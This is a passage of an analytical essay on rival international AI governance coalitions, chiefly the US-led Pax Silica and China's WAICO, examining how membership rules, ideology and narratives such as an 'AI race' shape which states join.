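The 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 form the looser group. Most of the statement is about investment and joint research, but the signatories also "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statement sets no rules, so a government that later passed a strict AI law would not be in breach, but it would be embarrassed by having signed.

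The inner group met in San Francisco in November for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The seven founders of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration there on 15 November, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated item from the Chinese financial site 金融界, listed Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission as likely to sign later that week, but this is weak evidence that they did.

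The ten governments agreed on how to identify two kinds of asset that need protection. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. These definitions are broad but useful in practice, because governments that want to control the same exports must first agree on which goods are sensitive.

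The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure supply-chain hubs
- the security and resilience of the technology

The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and it calls on members to enforce their national policies more strongly but does not make those policies uniform. The working groups could change that. Members would be cooperating in Keohane's sense if one group produced a shared list of controlled goods and they wrote it into their export rules.

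### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual meeting in Shanghai, where he also presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The ideas go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched at its Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. In it, China asked states that supply AI abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The founding members signed WAICO's agreement on 16 July 2026.

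China proposed opening WAICO to any sovereign state, whatever its political system. Guey and colleagues contrast this with the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders committed themselves to human rights and shared democratic values. Open membership could attract many states, but they may agree on little beyond wanting more AI.

Vaknin lists WAICO's purposes as training, joint research, developing standards, narrowing digital divides and widening access to AI. Most of these are services that members would receive, but a country that adopted WAICO's standards might have to change its procurement rules or the tests it requires of AI systems.

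Xi Jinping's offers at the Shanghai conference included places for 5,000 AI trainees from developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with six regional groups. These offers came from China, and some do not seem to require WAICO membership. The regional groups include ASEAN, to which Singapore and the Philippines belong, and the Arab League, to which Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong. All four countries are in Pax Silica and could presumably use the centres without joining WAICO.

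WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. In June 2026, before the July signing, Guey and colleagues found that it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no settled plan for who would fund it or make its decisions. Vaknin wrote in August that the operating mechanisms, budget and membership structure were still to be established, but took this from the June study, so the July agreement may already have settled some of these questions.

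WAICO had 38 members by 19 August, up from 29 a month earlier, according to a South China Morning Post count that Stanciuc cites. Most of the founders came from the Global South. WAICO drew more signatories in one day than Pax Silica gained in eight months, but China had spent a year preparing for that day. The two totals also measure different things, because the United States sought countries that could contribute to a supply chain, while China invited every country.

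### Fifteen institutions on one scale

To compare WAICO with other bodies, Guey and colleagues used public documents to code fifteen AI governance institutions and texts. They recorded whether each selects members by shared values, capability or region, or is open to every state. Their table also labels three cases simply as clubs. They also scored every institution and text from 0 to 5 for formalization, adding a point if it had a secretariat, a published charter, rules for voting, a budget or a clearly defined set of members.

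They then scored the emphasis each text places on certain principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative one that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Institution or text | Entry | Orientation | Formalization |
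|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all states | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | By capability | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | By shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
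| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that, apart from WAICO and the Chinese initiative behind it, no working international body combines membership open to all, without a test of values, with an agenda that puts development first. The BRICS statement on AI also scores +2.0 but comes from a small group. None of the eight Western-led cases received the top score for attention to the global gap in AI capacity, while six of the other seven did. This helps explain why poorer countries might want WAICO, although two of those six are China's own projects.

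The sample leaves out the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, which admits all states and works on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues defend the omission on the grounds that it is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI. Their claim therefore holds only for general AI organisations. Poorer countries could already go to the ITU for help with technology, even if no general AI organisation was devoted to providing it.

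The scoring method also makes WAICO look more isolated than it may be. The index counts three principles as positive and two as negative, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's recommendation. UNESCO is also open to all states, and its recommendation scores only half a point away from the Chinese initiative. A different judgement about a single principle would close that gap, and nobody has yet tested whether a second group of coders would reach the same scores.

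There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. It is a draft, and four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team coded WAICO from what China said it would be, but coded most of the other bodies from texts that governments had already negotiated or adopted. Early proposals tend to be broad and generous because no one has yet had to bargain over them. To its credit, the team published its data and made predictions that could turn out wrong. It expects that WAICO's members will be mostly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, that the founding arrangements will set no political condition for entry, and that few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Vaknin's description of the founders fits the first prediction.

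Guey and colleagues did not code Pax Silica, and it does not fit easily into their scheme. The scheme has a category for entry by capability, but the OECD principles are the only case in it. Pax Silica selects members partly by capability, since it wants chipmakers, mineral producers and countries on shipping routes, and partly by political willingness. Capability alone would have put Taiwan at the top of the list. Qatar's membership shows that Pax Silica does not require democracy.

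The orientation index suits Pax Silica even less. The Pax Silica Declaration contains nothing on human rights, little on safety beyond a reference to "trustworthy systems", and nothing on helping poor countries catch up. A coder would probably place it close to zero, beside the UN Dialogue. But the UN scores zero because its attention to rights and safety is offset by its attention to sovereignty and development, whereas Pax Silica would score close to zero because it mostly ignores all four. The divide between these concerns describes the Western institutions of 2019 to 2024 well, but not an American coalition that cares mainly about who makes the hardware and who can cut off the supply.

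### The draft letter

The letter that Reuters saw in August 2026 would have made this loose coalition exclusive. State Department officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately", according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. They argued that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not mention China. Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both bodies, had alarmed the officials.

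The argument has two weak points. First, Pax Silica had 25 signatories that August, so at least ten of the 35 addressees had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, not the Declaration whose obligations the officials invoked. Second, WAICO hardly duplicates Pax Silica, since their stated aims barely overlap. The claim that their expectations conflict is more plausible, since a country that helps enforce American export controls might find it awkward to do joint research with China. But the Declaration does not bar signatories from belonging to another body, so the department would have been adding a condition after governments had signed.

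China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". In November, after the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed groups, according to 金融界. Science and Technology Daily argued that the signatories' own companies would lose markets if China were excluded. None of these replies included a threat of consequences for countries that joined Pax Silica.

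The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Officials had at least considered making membership exclusive, but the Reuters report does not show that Washington sent the letter or expelled anyone. Such a warning can have an effect even if it is never sent. Later in August, Vaknin advised Israel to stay out of WAICO, partly because joining could create friction with the United States. Israel had joined China's infrastructure bank when the rivalry between the United States and China was milder.

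### Entry, duties and exclusivity

Pax Silica does reasonably well on the entry test. A coalition that wants to depend less on one dominant supplier needs alternative suppliers, and Pax Silica has recruited the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for chips and equipment, and Chile and Kazakhstan for minerals. The absence of Taiwan, Canada and Mexico is a weakness, though the separate joint statement partly makes up for Taiwan's absence.

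Whether WAICO needs the United States depends on which of its aims one takes seriously. China can provide cheap models and training by itself, so the organisation can spread AI without the United States, but it cannot make AI safe without it. China's proposal would let the United States join, which is enough for a founder to pass the entry test. The offer carried little risk for Beijing, however, because the US administration rejects global governance of AI and was never likely to accept.

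Both bodies have placed only weak duties on their members so far. Pax Silica has moved further on paper, since ten of its members have agreed on what they want to protect and have proposed working groups. WAICO has a more formal legal basis in an intergovernmental agreement, but its known aims call for little change in what members do at home. A Pax Silica member tightening an export licence because of a working group, or a WAICO member rewriting its technical standards, would be evidence of real duties.

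Pax Silica and WAICO differ most on exclusivity because the United States and China want different things from members. The United States wants to keep certain technology and minerals away from China, and a member with ties to both sides could pass them on. China wants customers for its models, users of its standards and support for its positions at the UN. A Pax Silica member can still provide these, and may be more valuable to China than a country that was already on its side.

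Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. If they are right, open membership is a good way to build a coalition, and China's tolerance of double membership is weak evidence that its motives are any less strategic than Washington's. The San Francisco Declaration may be the American answer to double membership. Working through ten chosen governments lets Washington share sensitive plans with those it trusts most and leave Kazakhstan in the outer group without expelling it.

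## How ideology decides who belongs

A government that founds its own international body needs a way to choose members, and ideology offers one. Ideology here means a lasting claim about how states should be governed, which a group uses to separate members from outsiders. Examples are "democracies should write the rules for AI" and "every government may run its digital affairs as it sees fit". A wish to buy fewer minerals from China is not ideological in this sense, because a dictator and a liberal could share it.

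Ideology can help a coalition in three ways:

- **Screening.** Founders can't know how a new member will behave, so they use its political system as a rough guide.
- **Drafting.** Governments that already agree on basic principles have less to argue about when they write a text.
- **Justification at home.** Voters may accept costs for the sake of freedom or independence that they would not accept for a chip supply agreement.

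### Shared democratic values

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) screened applicants for the "shared democratic values" its founders professed, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) describes how the group screened applicants. Each wrote a letter explaining what it was doing to ground AI in human rights, with up to 150 words on digital surveillance and restrictions on online content. A committee suggested checking the answers against outside measures, including Freedom House's freedom score, two indices of democracy and an index of AI surveillance. It set no minimum score. The indices informed a political judgement, which the members made by a two-thirds vote.

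GPAI's membership rules have changed since it merged with the OECD's AI work. A new member must now adhere to the OECD principles, actively promote AI grounded in human rights, supply experts and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, and a country does not have to be a democracy to join. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and does badly on all three freedom and democracy measures that the committee suggested in 2021, yet no member blocked it. The members may have hoped to draw Saudi Arabia towards their principles, or they may have wanted its money and energy.

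The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has stricter rules on who can join its AI convention. In the preamble, the parties speak of extending cooperation "to other States that share the same values" (Council of Europe (2024)). The convention is open to the Council's members, the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped to draft it. According to a note on accession from the Council of Europe (2025), any other state needs an invitation, which can come only after the convention enters into force. The parties must consent unanimously, so any one of them could keep China out.

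Shared values probably made the convention easier to draft. The negotiators worked from June 2022 to March 2024 (European Commission, 2025), which is quick for a binding treaty. But they left some difficult matters open. Each party must address risks from private companies, but it may either apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The negotiators also left out national defence and allowed parties to exempt activities that protect national security. By June 2026, 19 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified.

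### Digital sovereignty and development

China argues that a state's political system is no business of other states. Its UN ambassador circulated the text of the country's Global AI Governance Initiative in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023). The initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and calls for technology to be open source. It lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but proposes no test of whether a government practises them.

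In July 2026 China submitted *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) to the first meeting of a new UN body on the security of information technology. The paper presented digital sovereignty as a new principle that builds on China's older idea of cyber sovereignty, according to the ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Under the principle, each state may choose its own path in AI and its own suppliers, and "No country should be forced to take sides." China published the paper about three weeks before Reuters reported on the American draft letter.

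China pairs sovereignty with development, because the right to choose technology is worth little to a country that can't afford any. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) suit both ideas. A government with the weights can run and change the model without asking the supplier.

Digital sovereignty is an ideology in the sense used here because it is a claim that governments should govern AI, although its supporters present it as a refusal to bring ideology into AI. In its paper, China insists on governments' "leading role" and rejects letting private-sector governance replace that of the state. The ideology also separates insiders from outsiders, by their conduct and not their political system. States that attach political conditions to technology or form closed groups are outsiders, and by that standard the United States is the obvious one. *China calls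 for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, draws this contrast under a subheading that accuses the United States of weaponising AI. The article is in English, so it is better evidence of how China addresses foreigners than of how its leaders justify the policy at home.

Sovereignty makes agreement easy because no government has to change anything at home. For example, Xi wants AI to stay under human control, a goal almost any government could endorse. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Another government could sign the same sentence and mean control by courts or an elected parliament, so the two would not be following the same rule.

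### The American move from values to interests

In 2020 the first Trump administration presented GPAI as a way for democracies to shape AI together. The second Trump administration describes Pax Silica differently. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* quotes its founders describing an economic security order based on "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests". The State Department praised the coalition for "advancing national interests", according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Trump was president both times, so a change of party can't explain the change in language.

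Chatham House argues that the alliance between the United States and Europe is becoming a "coalition of capabilities", in which governments exchange economic benefits without a common purpose. It sees this as part of a wider loss of shared values that makes binding agreements harder. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, uses the same phrase approvingly in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. He thinks the coalition can give countries "with little else in common", such as Israel and Qatar, a stake in each other's success.

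WITA, a Washington trade association, says the early signatories were chosen because they hold chokepoints or complement countries that do. A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where one supplier can hold up everything else. Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for the think tank CEPA, disagreed. He noted that Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands were not among the first signatories, even though the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. Singapore and Israel did sign, and he thought neither held a significant chokepoint. He concluded that the United States cared more about whether a country's foreign policy matched its own than about chokepoints.

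Germany, the Netherlands and the EU had all joined Pax Silica by June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so Cytera's argument is weaker than when he made it. Even if he was right about the first members, the United States was not choosing them by ideology, because a monarchy can follow American foreign policy as easily as a democracy can.

The American approach still contains some ideology. The 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement said they aimed to champion "pro-growth" regulation, which is a claim about how states should govern, though a much narrower one than democracy. The EU added its own ideology by presenting its membership of Pax Silica as a step towards "tech sovereignty". A coalition based on interests can let each government justify its membership in terms that persuade its domestic audience.

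### Whether shared interests hold better

A week after Pax Silica launched, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued for a coalition of interests (*Forging a Pax Silica*). He observes that elections and cultural disputes now change foreign policy quickly, and that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept alliances steady. He argues that if an ally supplies something the United States needs, any American government would harm its own interests by breaking the arrangement, whatever it thought of the ally's politics. The ally would lose the unconditional promise it once had but gain a more reliable one for as long as it kept producing the goods.

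Leicht thinks AI makes this exchange more urgent for both sides. Middle powers need access to the most advanced models and can't count on getting it without offering something in return, even from a friendlier administration. The United States needs semiconductor manufacturing, robotics and advanced industry, and some allies are strong in these areas. He also thinks allied voters would be easier to persuade of this exchange than of an attempt at technological independence. Germany would find it easier to make industrial components with American AI than to build an AI industry from scratch.

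The objections are serious, and Leicht raises several of them himself:

- **The transition.** Old allies remember getting American protection without having to offer a chip factory in return. A deal that a newcomer would welcome feels to them like a demotion.
- **Unrelated demands.** In December 2025 the United States reportedly stopped carrying out a technology agreement with Britain in order to win concessions on other matters. An ally can supply exactly what it promised and still lose its access.
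- **Public attention.** Officials can make deals quietly while AI is a small part of the economy. Leicht contrasts a deal about 1 per cent of a country's GDP with one about 20 per cent.
- **Reshoring.** The United States wants to build at home the same industries that it values in its allies. If it succeeds, the allies' leverage disappears, and sharing technology with American firms would bring that day closer.

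Reshoring weakens the argument most, because the bargain depends entirely on mutual need. Fedasiuk's partial answer is that a country that builds its systems on American chips, cloud services and models would face high switching costs for decades. But those costs would make the customer depend on the United States, not the reverse, so they may hold a coalition together without making it any more reciprocal.

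The anthropologist Scott Atran defends the older view that moral culture and shared values make influence last, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Power beyond realpolitik* (2026). One of his examples is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. But Catholic and Protestant rulers made that peace without settling their religious differences, so it is an awkward example for a coalition based on values. It better supports Atran's related claim that order depends on legitimacy and mutual respect, and China would say the same of digital sovereignty.

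### The consistency test

A state's political system only roughly predicts which body it joins, which suggests that ideology alone does not decide membership. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies in the American coalition, and Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy by the usual measures, has joined both the coalition and WAICO. WAICO's founders also include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal, all of which hold competitive elections. Brazil and Senegal belong to GPAI as well, so they have accepted its human rights conditions but did not see them as a reason to refuse China's invitation to WAICO.

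The National named 21 members of Pax Silica in June 2026, including the EU, and 17 of them also belong to GPAI. The four exceptions are Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Although American officials may have stopped talking about democratic values, they still recruited mostly from the group of countries that professed them. The overlap would look much the same if the United States had chosen purely by capability or past alignment, because rich democracies make most of the equipment and materials the coalition wants, and many were American allies long before AI mattered. The exceptions are more informative because they show that the United States was willing to set political systems aside when a country had energy, capital or minerals to offer.

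China's openness is consistent with its doctrine, so a better test of its sincerity is how it treats foreign users of its technology. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on some AI technologies. Such limits are compatible with sovereignty, since a sovereign state may decide what it exports, but they are hard to reconcile with China's 2023 call for open-source sharing and its opposition to barriers in the AI supply chain.

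The United States has a similar problem with its own partners. Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who criticised Washington for "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" because it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls.

### Which rules members accept

Someone who thinks ideology matters could reply that membership is the wrong test of its influence, because states with different political systems may join the same supply coalition and still refuse to follow the same rules. Fedasiuk, who is enthusiastic about Pax Silica's mixed membership, expects only some of its partners to support standards for tracing where content comes from, or to want AI models that reject censorship.

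The Council of Europe convention only weakly supports this reply. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have not signed it, but none of them helped draft it, so they could not have signed without an invitation. India and South Korea, both democracies, have not signed either. Australia, Argentina and Costa Rica helped draft it but had not signed by June 2026. A political system hostile to the rules is therefore only one of several reasons for staying out.

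The texts are better evidence. Parties to the convention agree to protect people's ability to form opinions freely and take part in public debate. In its 2023 initiative, China calls for AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere with another state's "social order". A government that censors its critics could accept China's terms without changing its laws, but would have to change a good deal to comply with the convention. The reply is right to this extent, and this difference explains how a country can sell minerals to the United States while supporting China's position on sovereignty at the UN. The difference matters less for Pax Silica's present work, which is mostly about hardware and investment, but would matter more if its working groups began to write standards for AI models.

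### What governments agree on across ideologies

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes a Cambridge project that analysed 1,041 policy documents from a decade of AI governance to test whether international bodies are splitting into incompatible camps. Turobov counts nine bodies but names eight: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, APEC (a forum of Pacific economies), ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The team found the bodies converging on the same priorities, although it had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines. These priorities include accountability for algorithms, preparing workers for AI, data protection, security, and uses in health and climate policy.

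The bodies disagreed about methods. Turobov's main example is transparency:

- APEC emphasises that human officials should keep the final authority and review AI-supported decisions before using them.
- ASEAN wants citizens to know when an AI system affects a decision about them.
- The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local culture.
- The G20 relies on shared principles that each member carries out in its own way.

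Turobov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because, in his view, each produces AI decisions that people can examine, contest and correct. If he is right, countries could recognise each other's protections without adopting the same law, and they would not need to test each other's values before cooperating on much of AI governance. He also expects this convergence to last longer than a negotiated deal because it comes from shared problems rather than diplomatic goodwill.

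The finding is evidence against the idea that democracies and other states want entirely different things from AI policy. But the argument depends on the bodies being more independent of one another than they are. The United States belongs to six of the eight that Turobov names, and China to four. The G20 based its 2019 AI principles on the OECD's, so some of the convergence comes from copying. Bodies that work by consensus also tend to publish what no member objects to, and few governments publicly object to accountability or better health care. Turobov's list does not include Pax Silica or WAICO, where countries most clearly choose sides.

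A study of documents also can't establish that the different methods work equally well. For example, telling someone that an AI system helped to refuse them a loan doesn't give them a way to challenge the refusal. To compare the methods, researchers would have to follow real decisions in several countries and count how often people got mistakes corrected.

*Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) describes an earlier study by the same project, which found a sharper disagreement in 327 documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. APEC and the G20 favoured moving data freely across borders, while ASEAN and the African Union gave priority to data sovereignty so that their members could build their own AI industries. The researchers consider both positions rational and think they can coexist.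 Governments on either side could sign the same commitment to data protection, but they would still differ on whether a company could move its customers' data abroad.

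## How narratives recruit allies

Governments with different political systems can agree about what is happening and what they should do about it. A narrative here means an account of the present situation that identifies who is involved, what threatens them and what they must do. One such narrative is that the United States and its friends are in a contest with China, might lose it, and so must build faster. Unlike an ideology, a narrative describes current events, so events can prove it wrong. If China stopped developing advanced AI, this narrative would no longer be true, but people could still hold the ideological view that democracies should write the rules for AI.

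### How a story gains a partner

A government looking for partners starts by naming a shared threat. When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, Helberg presented the signing as a stand against coercion and blackmail, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* also reported his argument that "dependency is vulnerability". A minister who accepts this argument will also see a cheap Chinese mineral contract as a security risk.

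Great powers then make neutrality look risky. If the contest will have a winner, a country that waits may have to accept the winner's terms. Helberg offered a gentler version of this argument when he compared average growth of 4.7 per cent in Pax Silica countries with 1.5 per cent in the G7. The coalition was founded in December 2025 and could hardly have caused that growth, but the comparison makes it look like the winning side to countries deciding whether to join.

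Leaders also need words they can use at home, and members of Pax Silica describe the coalition differently. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it cooperation on economic security among "like-minded countries" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The European Commission promised new opportunities for European business. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs spoke of a "trusted and inclusive" AI ecosystem in *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*.

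Finally, a story changes what each side expects the others to do. If South Korea expects Japan to join a coalition, staying out looks more isolating. Rivals adjust too, so a story about a race can help start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is only one anecdote, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

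### Race, monopoly and shared danger

| Story | Cast | Danger | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The United States and its allies against China | China gets ahead and sets the rules | Build faster and sell abroad |
| Monopoly | One dominant country and those it leaves behind | Poorer countries lose access to AI | Share technology and give every state a voice |
| Shared danger | All countries, facing AI they may not control | An accident or misuse harms everyone | Agree on tests and limits |

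The race story is clearest in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction compares AI to the space race and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But the document opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the United States alone. That goal is awkward to offer allies, who would be helping another country to dominate. American officials seem to recognise the problem. They tell the race story mainly to Americans and talk to other governments about partnership and growth. The AI Opportunity Statement that they promoted to 35 governments mentions neither a race nor China, according to the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

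China's leaders tell the monopoly story, although Xi did not use the word "monopoly" in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. He called for "a symphony of international cooperation" in AI development instead of a solo by one country, and warned against "new historical injustice" (Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He did not identify that country as the United States. A Russian diplomatic academy directly accused Washington of using Pax Silica to secure a monopoly in AI (AI Centre MGIMO's *Digital economy* (2026)).

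Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks officials in Washington will dismiss lines like Xi's but are not the intended audience. The lines are aimed at the large majority of countries, which have no leading AI laboratory. These countries also have reason to doubt the message, because China is one of the two countries best placed to dominate AI. Kendra Schaefer, another of the specialists, thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

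The United States has begun to compete for the same audience. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios warned that "Developing countries are falling behind developed economies", according to the White House. Xi had described a similar problem and attributed it to exclusion. Kratsios instead blamed bureaucracy and centralised control, and proposed building on American technology as the remedy.

In the shared-danger narrative, which governments used in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the threat is the technology itself. This narrative can bring rivals together because neither has to be the enemy, but for the same reason it is a poor way to build a bloc against anyone.

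A government can gain standing through the narrative it tells about AI. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that she knew of no earlier occasion when he had mentioned the risk of losing control of AI specifically. He raised human control of AI again when he met Trump in Shenzhen that November, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

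According to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged behind. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has more reason, in Lu's view, to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries, especially in markets where Chinese companies want customers. Lu leaves open whether the concern is sincere. Xi also combined the shared danger with the monopoly story when he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American chip controls well.

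### The American move from safety to opportunity

Fifteen months after the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, JD Vance began his speech in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity (Shivaram, NPR, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and invited foreign partners to work with American firms (The Washington Times, 2025). By 2026 Helberg had made the contrast a slogan for Pax Silica: "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" (Lokmat Times). The AI Opportunity Statement does not contain the word "safety".

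The Biden and Trump administrations both described a race with China, but used it to justify different policies. Transformer argues that Biden's officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work, might arrive soon and give whoever built it a permanent lead. So they tried to slow China by denying it chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, and they define winning as market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

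Transformer links each policy to a group of companies and funders. Anthropic, which wants tight export controls, held views close to the Biden administration's. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and is closer to Sacks. Several of Trump's officials came from technology investment or from companies that sell AI to the military. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and Helberg has advised the chief executive of Palantir. Silicon Valley investors also paid for a campaign against a Californian safety bill in 2024, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

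These ties show that the companies had access to officials, but not that they changed policy. An official who honestly doubted that AGI was near would also prefer exports to controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the organisations that shaped Biden's approach.

Voters are a less likely cause. In an April 2026 Change Research survey, a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But the race story does suit Trump's own supporters. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Even among Republicans, talk of winning the race may be losing its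 impact, as Republican congressman Blake Moore worried in January (Roll Call, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, 2026).

The administration still worries about dangerous AI, and its Action Plan includes sections on biosecurity and on testing the most advanced models for national security risks. But it treats these risks mainly as threats the United States must protect itself against, and less as a reason to work with rivals. As a result, Washington now offers allies investment and technology instead of a part in writing safety tests, and asks them to keep regulation light in return.

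### Is there really a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case against the race story in 2018, warning that the rhetoric could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer extract, in which he says the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

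The best evidence for this view is China's plans. Transformer reports that the country's main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state racing to build AGI probably would do.

Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications that appeared by 2024, along with major policy documents. They found critics making three main complaints:

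- Americans exaggerate China's abilities, as they once exaggerated Soviet bombers and missiles.
- Technology companies and defence contractors use the story to resist regulation and win public money.
- The story does harm by encouraging military uses of AI, discouraging joint research and pressing other countries to choose sides.

The complaint about exaggeration is less convincing now than when it was made. One work they reviewed counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, but by mid-2026 Lu was describing Chinese models as approaching the frontier. However, China's progress in catching up does not settle whether it is pursuing the same goal as the United States.

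*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race story weakens rules at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". If that is right, the story that attracts partners also leaves them with less to cooperate on, because countries that think they are in a race don't want to accept rules that might slow them down.

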